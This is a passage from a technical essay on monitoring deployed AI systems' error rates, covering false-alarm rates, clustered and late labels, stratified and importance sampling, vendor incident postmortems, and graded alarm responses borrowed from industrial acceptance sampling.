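√(0.58 × 0.42 / 655) ≈ 1.93 percentage points.

The 4-point fall is 2.07 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of 3.8%, just under the 5% limit. But MarginLab also estimated the baseline from a limited number of runs, and one commenter pointed out that the method seemed to ignore this. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the p-value would be about 14%. For the fall to stay significant, the baseline would have needed well over 5,000 runs.

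The tracker also gives chance several opportunities. Thirty daily tests at the 5% level produce at least one significant result in 79% of months in which nothing has changed, and the weekly and monthly tests add more. Dividing the 5% among the three time windows would lower the limit for each to 1.7%, and the monthly result would miss it even with a perfectly known baseline. (This correction is somewhat strict, because the windows overlap.)

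In the tracker's favor, it appears to use the same 50 tasks every day, and an agent that always solves some tasks and never solves others has less variable results than 50 coin tosses. Suppose it solves 60% of the tasks nine times in ten and the rest one time in ten. The average is still 58%, but the noise is about 40% smaller, and the fall would be significant even against a baseline of only 655 runs. Comparing each task with its own earlier results would show whether the noise is actually smaller.

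Shared conditions on a given day have the opposite effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that computing resources alone changed the score on another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench, by 6 points. On SWE-bench, giving the agent five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, but did not measure this effect. If a slow server affects all 50 tasks at once, their results are not independent.

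In the same Hacker News thread, an engineer on the Claude Code team wrote that a fault introduced on January 26 had been found and rolled back on January 28. The fault was real, but it is weak evidence that the tracker's test works as promised, because those three days contributed only about 150 of the 655 runs. The pass rate on those days would have had to fall by 17 or 18 points to account for the whole monthly decline.

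A co-author of SWE-bench recommended using 300 tasks and running them five or ten times a day. Five runs of each task would detect a change of about 2.5 points in a day if all the results were independent. That would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day, 30 times the $100 to $150 that 50 tasks cost through Anthropic's paid interface. MarginLab appears to have kept the small daily sample, since the thresholds later reported for the tracker were 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. If the runs were independent, a threshold of 13.8 points for 50 runs would correspond to 5.2 for 350 and 2.6 for 1,400, so the reported longer-term thresholds are slightly too low.

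### False alarms from an estimated baseline

Two teams could follow the same instructions and get the same baseline estimate but have very different false-alarm rates, because their true error rates could differ. In the running example, a 2% baseline estimated from 2,000 labels would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the true rate is 2.6%, the ten-error chart gives a false alarm every 27 days instead of every 134. If it is 1.4%, the chart gives one about every 1,700 days.

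Researchers often average over such differences. *Modeling and detecting change in temporal networks* (2016) reports the average run length across many simulated users, each with a different estimated baseline, and finds comparable performance with 25, 50 and 1,000 baseline samples. This average is useful for comparing methods, but a team has only one baseline, and its own false-alarm rate may differ from the average.

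*Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) shows that the average run length, the mean number of samples before a false alarm, can be misleading. Its limits allow a 25% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 samples, including the effect of uncertainty about the baseline. With a known baseline, that chance corresponds to an average run length of about 3,450 samples. With an estimated baseline, the average rises to about 6,800, although the chance is still 25%. A chart with a known baseline and an average of 6,800 would have only a 14% chance. The average rises partly because the limits are wider and partly because some users' baseline estimates happen to make false alarms very rare.

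*Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (2022) set up nine charts on a simple artificial example, with false-alarm rates of 3% to 5% in the set-up data. On new data from the unchanged process, the rates ranged from 0% to 10%. All are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 new points per chart, so chance could explain much of the spread.

The operator has three ways to deal with an uncertain baseline:

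- **Label more.** With 8,000 baseline labels the margin of error is half as large, and equally bad luck gives a false alarm every 55 days. Collecting the labels takes 40 days at 200 a day.
- **Raise the limit.** With an alarm at twelve errors, a true baseline of 2.6% gives a false alarm every 153 days, but the average delay in detecting a 4% error rate rises from 3.6 days to 9.3.
- **Test against the baseline sample.** The operator compares today's labels with the original 2,000 instead of treating 2% as exact. *Statistical process control via p-values* covers such two-sample tests. The promised run length then holds on average over all the baselines the team might have drawn, although a team with an unlucky one still gets more false alarms.

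Setting an e-detector's tolerable error rate at the top of the margin of error keeps false alarms within the promised rate here, but leads to the longer detection delays calculated earlier.

### Labels that share a cause

Reviewers may prefer to read whole conversations, because they need the earlier turns to judge the later ones. Suppose that 200 labels come from 40 conversations with five answers each, and that the correlation between two answers in the same conversation is 0.3. The variance of the error count is larger than for independent labels by a factor of

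1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2.

The 200 labels are therefore as informative as about 91 (200/2.2) independent ones. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of such clusters, the ten-error chart gives a false alarm on a healthy system about every 20 days instead of every 134. Raising the limit to 14 errors reduces false alarms to one every 164 days, but the chart then takes ten days on average to detect a doubling of the error rate.

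The e-process guarantee fails here as well, because the chance of an error on the next label can exceed the tolerable rate. After one wrong answer in a conversation, another answer in it has a 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98, or about 31%, chance of being wrong. The operator can restore the guarantee by placing one bet per conversation, on its share of wrong answers, as long as the expected share stays within the tolerable rate.

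Drawing single answers at random from the whole stream avoids most of this. If the day's 50,000 outputs come from 10,000 conversations of five answers each, a random sample of 200 contains on average fewer than two pairs of answers from the same conversation. Reading whole conversations is still worthwhile if it takes less than 45% as much time per answer as reading single answers, because reviewers can then label enough extra answers to make up for the correlation.

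Random sampling does not help when the whole stream changes from day to day. Suppose the system gets 1.5% of easy requests wrong and 4% of hard ones. If 20% of requests are hard on weekdays and 50% are hard at weekends, the error rate rises from 2% on weekdays to 2.75% at weekends. The ten-error chart then gives a false alarm about every 50 days, and nearly three quarters of these come at weekends, although the system is no worse at either kind of request. The operator can adjust for the difficulty of requests, as the tests on surgeons' records did for patients' risk. An e-detector with a tolerable rate of 3% needs no adjustment, because the weekday and weekend rates are both below it.

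Measurements can also resemble the ones just before them, as they did at the factory in *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification*. If checks were independent, the probability of two false alarms in a row would be 0.0027², or about seven in a million. When one unusual measurement tends to follow another, such pairs are much more common. The researchers chose not to model this dependence because the factory wanted simple rules for stopping the line.

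When the causes of the extra variation are unknown, the operator can still measure it. The Laney p′-chart compares how much the daily error rates varied during the baseline period with how much the binomial distribution predicts, and widens the limits by that ratio. For the clustered conversations, the ratio should be about √2.2, or 1.48, which moves the upper limit from ten errors to 13 and gives a false alarm about every 93 days. But if a real fault caused a few bad days during the baseline period, the limits will be wider still, and the chart may not flag similar faults later.

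Late labels can cause false alarms even when the sample is random. Suppose a healthy system's daily sample of 200 outputs contains 4 errors, a rate of 2%. If reviewers confirm all 4 errors the same day but leave half of the correct outputs for later, 4 of the 102 labels available that evening are errors, or 3.9%, and the error rate seems to have nearly doubled. The operator can avoid this by grouping labels by the day the system produced the output, and judging a day only once nearly all its labels are in. This delays every alarm by the time the slowest labels take.

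### Watching many streams at once

An operator with ten languages, 20 large customers and five types of error could draw 1,000 charts, one for each combination. If each chart gave one false alarm a year, the team would get nearly three a day.

The simplest remedy is again to divide the false-alarm allowance among the charts. To keep the total at one false alarm a year, each chart may give only one in 1,000 years. For a CUSUM with the running example's error rates, this adds about ln(1,000)/0.0079, or 870 labels, to the detection delay. That would be tolerable if every chart had 200 labels a day. But if 200 labels a day are spread over 200 combinations of customer and language, each combination gets only one a day, and collecting 870 takes more than two years.

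A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. To limit that share to 10%, the operator ranks the day's 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × 0.1/1,000. All streams up to that rank get an alarm. For example, if 20 streams have p-values of 0.002 or less, all 20 get an alarm, whereas dividing the 10% equally among the streams would require a p-value of 0.0001 or less from each. *Statistical process control via p-values* notes that researchers have used this method to monitor many processes since at least 2009.

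The limit is most useful when real problems are common. On a day when no error rate has risen, every alarm is false, and a 10% limit still allows a one-in-ten chance of at least one false alarm. A team that checks daily could get false alarms on about one day in ten.

Most operators would do better to run a single test on the whole stream and look for the affected part only after an alarm. *Statistical process control via p-values* does this with closed testing, which flags a language as affected only if it and every group of languages that includes it show a significant change. This limits the chance of wrongly flagging any unaffected language after an alarm. However, a rise in one small language may never trigger the overall test, so an operator should keep separate charts for the few groups where a missed rise would do the most harm.

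### Predictions that change the outcomes

Some AI systems influence the events that later serve as their labels. Suppose a hospital model marks 100 patients as likely to be readmitted, and 50 of them would be if nobody intervened. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for 80 of the 100, chosen without regard to who would be readmitted, and prevent half of the readmissions in that group. Only 30 patients come back, so the model's predictions seem to be right 30% of the time instead of 50%, and that figure would fall further if doctors acted on more of them.

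Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, studied how to monitor models whose predictions influence treatment. Monitoring only untreated patients, the obvious solution, can cause more false alarms or delay the detection of real problems, because these patients are mostly those with low predicted risk and the group changes as doctors gain or lose trust in the model.

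Their alternative is to compare patients with the same predicted risk. If untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% used to have complications 30% of the time and now have them 45% of the time, the model has become less accurate, regardless of how many patients doctors treat. The comparison works if treatment decisions depend only on the predicted risk and other recorded facts, or if any remaining bias stays constant. A hospital can't fully verify either condition from its records.

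To allow for an uncertain baseline, the method also judges each new patient against an estimate based only on earlier patients, and sets the alarm limits by simulation to account for errors in that estimate. Feng and colleagues aimed for a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole simulated monitoring period. When they kept retraining the model on stable data, the chance was about 10% if they measured changes in percentage points of risk, and higher, though no more than 20%, if they used a log-odds scale. The false-alarm rate can therefore exceed its target because of a technical choice that few users would notice.

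They then applied the method to records of nausea and vomiting after surgery, using 200 patients as the baseline and accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm. Monitoring started in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. Feng and colleagues suggest several causes, including new medication practices and a different mix of patients during the pandemic. These are plausible, but a single alarm is not strong evidence when the method has a 20% chance of a false one.

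In a companion study, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared ways of monitoring a simulated readmission model. They limited the chance of a false alarm to 10% over 4,000 patients and made the model worse after the first 500. A simple monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected all patients, but among the slowest in other cases. It was fast partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when doctors began using it. A fast alarm can therefore come from a monitor that was already reacting to something else.

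Of the methods that accounted for treatment, a test for overconfident predictions in any group of patients was the most sensitive. Assigning treatments at random removes the bias, but it sped up detection in some cases and slowed it in others because it changed how many patients received each treatment.

This matters when the label is a later event that the output could have influenced, such as a customer's complaint or a patient's recovery. It doesn't affect an operator whose reviewers judge the output itself, for example by checking whether a refund amount follows the company's policy.

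### What would settle the dispute

Calculations can show how false alarms multiply under given conditions, but measuring how common those conditions are requires records from live systems. A useful record would list every alarm, what the investigation found, and how long the monitor had been running. The Eindhoven hospital's study of its organ outlines did not test the false-alarm rate.

Operators could also replay detectors on stored labels by fixing each detector's threshold in advance, running the detector over a period that a thorough investigation found to be healthy, and counting the alarms. The labels must stay in their original order, because shuffling them would remove the clusters, weekly patterns and slow changes that make the actual false-alarm rate differ from the promised one. To compare detection delays as well, operators can add artificial errors from a chosen day onward.

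A year of healthy data would show whether the false-alarm rate is far above the promised one. A daily chart that actually averages one false alarm every 134 days gives 2.7 a year, and six or more in only about 6% of years. If the true baseline were 2.6%, the chart would average 13 or 14 false alarms a year and almost always give at least six. Checking a promised rate of one false alarm in ten years is much harder and would require several operators to pool their records.

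Replays cannot always test adaptive methods fairly, because a rule that selects which outputs to label may select some that nobody labeled at the time. A fair test requires at least one period in which reviewers labeled far more outputs than usual, including many that no warning signal had flagged.

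## Second dispute: does a random sample see the errors that matter?

The detection delays calculated so far assume that a harmful rise in errors affects the whole stream. Many faults affect only a small part of it, so the overall error rate barely rises. Critics of random sampling conclude that reviewers should focus on the outputs most likely to be wrong or to do harm. Defenders reply that nobody knows in advance which outputs those are. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described faults they were slow to find, and each side can cite these accounts.

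### A routing fault in 0.8% of requests

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on August 5, 2025, the company's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which were configured for an upcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 to how the company balanced traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The harm was uneven across users, because someone whose request went to the wrong server would probably reach the same server with the next one.

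Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late in the month. By then two other faults had begun, one of which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

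Anthropic did not publish an error rate for the misrouted requests. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that they failed 50% of the time and all others failed at the running example's baseline of 2%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall error rate is

0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 50% ≈ 2.4%.

A CUSUM designed for exactly this rise, with 200 random labels a day and a false alarm every 134 days, would take about 23 days on average to detect it. The daily limit of ten errors would take 44 days. The fault stayed at this level for 24 days and then became much worse, so even the ideal CUSUM would typically have raised an alarm only around then.

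With 16% of requests affected, the overall rate is 9.7%. If that share had lasted a whole day, the daily limit would have had more than a 99% chance of raising an alarm. These results depend heavily on the assumed failure rate. If misrouted requests failed only 10% of the time, the daily limit would take about eight days to raise an alarm, even at the peak.

Reviewing ten misrouted requests would have been far more informative. At a 50% failure rate, they would contain at least three errors 95% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for ten healthy outputs.

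### Three product changes in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a second wave of complaints to three changes in its coding agent:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed this on April 7, after users complained.
- On March 26, it shipped a change that should have deleted Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until the fix on April 10.
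- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. This hurt coding quality, and the company removed it on April 20.

The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test only when they ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the instructions one at a time. Code reviews and automated tests had also missed the deletion bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce.

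Only the deletion bug clearly supports the critics of random sampling, because it affected a particular kind of session. The other two changes reached a large part of the traffic, so a random sample would have contained many affected outputs. The short-answer instruction was hard to detect because its effect was small. If the 3% drop means three percentage points on a test that the model normally passes 60% of the time, detecting it with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 90% power takes about 2,300 independent runs. Concentrating on suspicious outputs would not help much, because the decline was broad. The operator needs more labels or a direct comparison with and without the change, such as the one Anthropic eventually ran.

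### Similar incidents at OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints about its coding agent, although neither staff use nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found no single large cause but several small ones, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

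In August 2026, users on OpenAI's forum complained in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that a smaller model was answering requests meant for GPT-5.6. One wrote that the interface still named the larger model. OpenAI reportedly said this affected about 3% of turns in its Pro and Thinking modes. Earlier that month, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), another version had intermittently returned incomplete or malformed answers for about 11 hours. Automatically checking the format of every output could catch many such failures without reviewers.

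OpenAI opened another investigation on October 27, announced in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). The notice listed three affected APIs but initially gave neither the cause nor the share of requests affected. Such notices confirm that degradations keep happening, but they don't help much in choosing a monitoring method unless the company also explains how it found the fault.

### Sampling by group

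The easiest improvement is to record where each reviewed output came from. In the example of the routing fault, 200 random labels a day include an average of 1.6 from the wrong servers, and 0.8 of those are errors. The third error from those servers arrives in less than four days on average, while the pooled CUSUM takes 23 days. A healthy group of this size would produce three errors within five days 0.06% of the time. Even if the operator examined 100 such groups every five days, a false alarm would occur only about every 80 days.

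Stratified sampling divides the stream into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If the operator reviews ten outputs a day from each of 20 groups, an alarm set at three errors in any one group has a 95% chance of detecting the assumed routing fault on its first full day. The 20 groups together give a false alarm about every 58 days. But the groups have to match the fault. The servers that received the misrouted requests were meant for long inputs, so a sample from them could consist mostly of long requests that they handled properly. The operator would have to group requests by both server and length.

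When reviewers sample groups at different rates, the operator must weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose the suspect servers produce 400 of the day's 50,000 outputs, and reviewers check 40 of these and 160 of the other 49,600.

| Group | Outputs | Reviewed | Errors found | Outputs represented by each review | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect servers | 400 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
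| All others | 49,600 | 160 | 3 | 310 | 930 |
| Total | 50,000 | 200 | 23 | | 1,130 |

The estimated error rate is 1,130 / 50,000, or 2.3%. Without weights, 23 errors in 200 reviews would give an estimate of 11.5%. The weighted estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, almost the same as for 200 random labels. The extra reviews therefore barely improve the precision of the overall estimate, but they show that half of the answers from one group are wrong.

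Neyman allocation, a standard rule, makes the overall estimate as precise as possible by giving each group a share of the reviews proportional to its number of outputs times the standard deviation of its labels, √(p(1 − p)). In this example, the rule assigns only about six of the 200 reviews to the suspect servers, and even that requires the operator to know their error rate already. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider the rule generally infeasible for monitoring because estimating each group's variance takes many labels.

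The rule also treats every error as equally bad. To estimate total harm, the operator multiplies each group's share by the harm per error. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 outputs set refund amounts, an error there does 25 times as much harm as one elsewhere, and both groups have a 2% error rate. The refund outputs should then get about half of the reviews, although they make up only 4% of the stream. Unequal harm is a good reason to depart from proportional sampling even if the operator doesn't know where the next fault will occur.

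### Oversampling suspicious outputs

Importance sampling applies the same weighting to individual outputs. Each output gets a suspicion score, for example from a machine grader or the model's own uncertainty, and outputs with higher scores are more likely to be sent to reviewers. The operator then weights each label by the inverse of the output's chance of selection, so an output with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. On average the estimate equals the true error rate, even if the scores are poor, as long as every output has some chance of selection.

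Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combined importance sampling with stratification and tested the method on six datasets. For a proprietary model with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels chosen by the combined method gave as precise an estimate as about 3,200 random ones. With importance sampling alone, 500 labels were worth about 2,100 random ones, and with stratification alone, about 1,300. At 2,500 labels, the combined method was no better than importance sampling alone. On breast-cancer data, importance sampling alone was no better than random selection. An operator with good scores can expect to need substantially fewer labels, but should first test the scores on past labels.

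Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It selects posts with a probability roughly proportional to

number of views × (risk score)^γ,

where γ controls how strongly the sample favors risky posts. In three policy areas, γ = 1 increased the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone.

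Raising γ narrows the confidence interval only up to a point. In the team's simulation with 10,000 labels, moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and γ = 2 narrowed it by a further 15%. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. With such extreme targeting, a violation scored as harmless is very unlikely to be sampled, so it gets a very large weight if reviewers find it. The example with the suspect servers has a mild form of this problem, since one more error among the other outputs would raise the estimate from 2.3% to 2.9%.

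### Fixed test prompts

An operator can also send the same test prompts to live servers at regular intervals and compare the answers with earlier ones. This requires no access to private conversations, and the difficulty of the requests stays constant because the prompts never change.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests per check. Their software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that it can measure the distance between answers. For each prompt, it then calculates

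2 × average distance between old and new answers − average distance among old answers − average distance among new answers.

This is zero on average if nothing has changed. To see whether the total over all prompts could be due to chance, the software repeatedly shuffles the old and new answers and recalculates the total. It then accumulates the evidence from successive checks, as an e-process does.

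In tests with deliberate changes, the next check detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and lower numerical precision. A small change in the randomness setting took 18 checks to detect. The method also flagged a real change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

Cheaper tests use prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words or word fragments. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts always produce the same first fragment, but near a tie, a tiny change in the model can alter how often each one appears. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, find such prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those whose answers differ. They report accuracy similar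 to that of methods with more access to the model, at a thirtieth of the cost of comparable black-box tests.

These tests detect changes whether or not the changes do harm. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 commercial model services hourly for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, but had no independent record to confirm them. For one provider of the Kimi K2 model, Leshin and colleagues found a change at nearly every check. An operator should therefore treat a detected change, like an input shift, as a reason to label more outputs.

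Test prompts can also miss a fault in a small part of the system. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, only about six of 800 test requests do. The operator has to send a set of prompts directly to each type of server, which an outside customer usually cannot do. After the routing fault, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Any test that did not leave a session idle for an hour would still have missed the deletion bug.

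### What complaints can reveal

User reports led Anthropic to the faults in both postmortems, but they were hard to interpret at first. To see why, suppose users report 1% of errors. A healthy system with 1,000 errors a day then averages ten reports a day, with a standard deviation of about three. The assumed routing fault raises the average to 12, an increase too small to notice amid the normal daily variation.

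The same reports are much more useful if the operator knows which servers handled the requests. Reports about the affected servers would rise from an average of 0.08 a day to 2. Two or more would arrive on 59% of days with the fault and 0.3% of days without it. In October 2025, the Codex team began linking each report to the hardware that had produced the answer, and was soon triaging more than 100 issues a day.

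Complaints are still a poor measure of the error rate. They can rise because of publicity or a new feedback button, and users cannot report mistakes they don't notice. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who points out that automated workflows hide a drop in quality until several tasks later. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured share of views that went to violating content. Reports are therefore best used to decide where reviewers should look.

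Some users do much of the investigation themselves. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had become more likely to edit code before researching it. Her results fit the causes Anthropic later identified, but one set of session files doesn't show how common the problem was among all users.

### Severe errors that are very rare

Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a severe error, such as another customer's private data. A system that produces 50,000 outputs a day makes five such errors daily. Reviewers who check 200 random outputs a day will find one every 50 days on average, and in that time the system will have made about 250. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, they would need to check about 30,000 outputs and find no severe errors (by the rule of three), which would take 150 days.

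Social media companies have the same problem when they estimate the prevalence of harmful content, the share of views that go to posts violating their rules. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company labels a sample of views and, for some types of violation, samples more heavily where violations are more likely. It gives an example range of 0.18% to 0.20% for one kind of content. A simple random sample would need about 730,000 labels for a 95% interval that narrow. For the rarest violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. Its example limit of 0.04% would take about 7,500 random views without a violation.

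Pinterest gets enough labels by having a language model judge the sampled posts. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can typically detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. As with the machine graders, wrong flags distort low rates the most. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of posts violate a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the flagged posts don't violate the rule. Someone therefore has to check each apparent severe error before the operator counts it.

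An operator who mainly wants to find severe errors should look where they are likely. Suppose an automatic filter flags 500 of each day's 50,000 outputs, including four of the five with severe errors. If reviewers spend 100 of their 200 daily reviews on flagged outputs, they find a severe error about every 1.25 days. If they spend the other 100 on the 49,500 outputs that the filter passes, they find the fifth kind of error, the one the filter misses, only about every 495 days. The filter thus makes it much easier to find the errors it was built for, but it hardly helps to show that other severe errors are rare.

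### Faults that nobody expected

The main argument for random sampling is that it can find errors nobody expected. A targeted sample finds the faults that somebody anticipated when choosing the groups, scores or test prompts. Before August 2025, for example, few people would have thought of short requests on long-input servers as a high-risk group. Reviewers with a random sample find errors of every kind in proportion to how often they occur, and they can later search the stored labels for new patterns.

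The random part of a sample also shows when the targeting has stopped working. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a risk score that became much worse at recognizing violations, the weighted estimate remained nearly unbiased, but its confidence interval widened by 63%. If reviewers had seen only posts above a fixed score, weighting could not have corrected for the violations below it. When Pinterest replaces its scoring model, it compares the results under the old and new scores, and sometimes also compares them with results from a sample that ignores the scores.

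But in the routing example, random labels would have revealed the fault within days only if the operator had sorted them by server. The critics' argument therefore justifies sorting labels by group and adding some targeted reviews, but not giving up the random sample.

### Finding the right mix

Companies are more likely to explain faults that users have already noticed, so published postmortems probably exaggerate the importance of complaints and cannot settle how many reviews should be random. To decide that, an operator needs a record of all its faults, including those it found before anyone complained. For each fault, the record should give the share of traffic affected, the error rate within that share, the harm done and the method that first detected it. More targeted reviews are worthwhile if the most harmful faults nearly always appear in groups the operator already tracks, but the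 random sample should stay large if many of those faults first appear there.

Planted faults would provide evidence faster. One team could introduce faults into a copy of the system that serves no real users. A second team could then compare the monitoring methods without knowing what the faults are. Some of the faults should come from people who did not help choose the groups or test prompts, because otherwise the test would favor targeting.

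The overlap between random sampling and user reports can also suggest how many faults both have missed. Suppose the random sample finds 10 faults in a year and user reports find 12, with four in common. User reports then caught 40% of the faults in the sample. If the two methods work independently, user reports also caught about 40% of all faults, so the total is about 30. The two methods together found 18, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because conspicuous faults are easier to find by either method.

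## Third dispute: what an alarm should set off and how much to spend

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the system automatically, so that no wrong answers go out while people decide what to do. The alternative is a graded response, in which the operator first labels more outputs, then investigates and restores the previous version, and suspends the system only if those steps fail. The choice also affects the labeling budget, because a team that can check an alarm with little effort can tolerate more false alarms.

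### Stopping at the first alarm

Even a good monitor gives many false alarms. If harmful rises occur once every 90 days on average and the monitor gives a false alarm every 134 days, about 60% of its alarms are real. The daily limit of seven errors gives a false alarm every nine days, so only about 9% of alarms are real.

Suspending a system withholds correct answers even when the alarm is real. If a system gives 50,000 answers a day with a 4% error rate, a day's suspension prevents 2,000 wrong answers and withholds 48,000 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 24 times as much harm as a correct one does good, which is plausible for drug doses but not for film recommendations. Going back to the previous version is much less disruptive because users keep getting answers, but it works only if an update caused the rise. This was the case in spring 2026, when Anthropic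 ended two of its three faults by reversing the change.

The operator can also test an alarm before doing anything drastic. Wald's sequential test, with the same risks as before, takes about 300 labels. Among the alarms it confirms, about 96% are real. At 200 labels a day the test takes a day and a half, during which the system gives 1,500 extra wrong answers, so this is a good moment to bring in more reviewers. A rollback is easy to undo and needn't wait for the result, whereas a suspension usually should. (A single confirmed leak of customer data may justify suspension by itself.)

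A theoretical result also supports grading the response. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes Girshick and Rubin's 1952 work on the most profitable way to run a machine that may break down after any item. They assumed known costs and a known, constant chance of a breakdown. When inspection costs money, the best rule uses a running score with two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the operator makes the next item without inspecting it. Between the two, the operator inspects the next item, and above the upper one, the operator stops the machine. The score resembles the Shiryaev–Roberts score, except that it also rises when items go uninspected, because the machine is more likely to have broken down as time passes. So even with only three possible actions, going straight from light sampling to a stop is not the best policy.

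### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

Manufacturers have used graded responses for decades. Under the international standard for acceptance sampling, ISO 2859-1, inspectors change how strictly they judge a supplier's lots according to how recent lots did. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives these rules:

| Current inspection | Recent results | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row | Tightened |
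| Tightened | Five lots in a row pass | Normal |
| Tightened | Five lots fail | Discontinue inspection |
| Normal | Switching score reaches 30 | Reduced |
| Reduced | One lot fails | Normal |

Tightened inspection usually keeps the same sample size but allows fewer defects. The switching score rises with each good lot and returns to zero after a bad one, so a supplier needs a long run of good lots to earn reduced inspection and loses it with a single failure. The 2026 edition adds a further reward for consistently good quality, which ISO calls skip-lot inspection: inspectors skip some lots, chosen at random.

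The rules could apply to AI outputs, since the previous edition, ISO (1999), already covered data, records and administrative procedures. With the three-day audits of 600 labels that fail at 19 errors, a healthy system fails one audit about every 84 days, but it fails two out of five only about every 700 days. If the error rate doubles, the second failure comes after about a week. Tightening inspection after two failures in five audits is a reasonable response to moderate evidence.

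The last step, discontinuing inspection, comes far too late for an AI operator because it requires at least seven failed audits, two under normal inspection and five under tightened. That takes 21 days, in which a doubled error rate produces 21,000 extra wrong answers. Unlike a factory's customer, who can refuse failed lots, an AI system's users can't refuse those answers. An operator who borrows these rules should still reduce checking gradually when audits pass, but should replace the seven-failure requirement for stopping with a confirmation test.

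### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge, who had worked on the lot-sampling tables with Romig, published a plan in 1943 for production lines whose output isn't divided into lots. Inspectors check every item until i in a row are good. They then check only a random fraction f until they find a defect, and then go back to checking every item.

Suppose i is 50 and f is 0.4%. At a 2% error rate, the reviewers need an average of 87 outputs to find 50 correct ones in a row. They then sample one output in 250, and find the next error after 50 labels on average, or 12,500 outputs. Each cycle thus takes about 137 labels for 12,587 outputs. In general, if p is the error rate,

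average share checked = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i),

which is 1.1% at an error rate of 2% and 3.0% at 4%. (The formula is a long-run average, though Mayureesawan found it very accurate in simulated production runs of 2,000 items or more.)

A manager would therefore notice a doubling of the error rate from the reviewers' hours alone. The workload averages about 545 labels a day on a healthy system, with a standard deviation of about 200, and rises to 1,500 when the error rate doubles. But the plan needs far more than the 200 daily labels in the running example. Lowering f to about 0.15% reduces the average to 200 at the baseline error rate and about 560 after it doubles.

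Errors are also common enough here that reviewers would return to full checking about four times a day even when the system is healthy. Hryniewicz considers switching after a single defect the plan's weakest point because such frequent changes are hard to organize. Dodge and Torrey's 1951 version returns to full checking only if a second defect turns up within k sampled items of the first. With k = 50, the workload falls to about 335 labels a day at the baseline error rate and 810 if that rate doubles.

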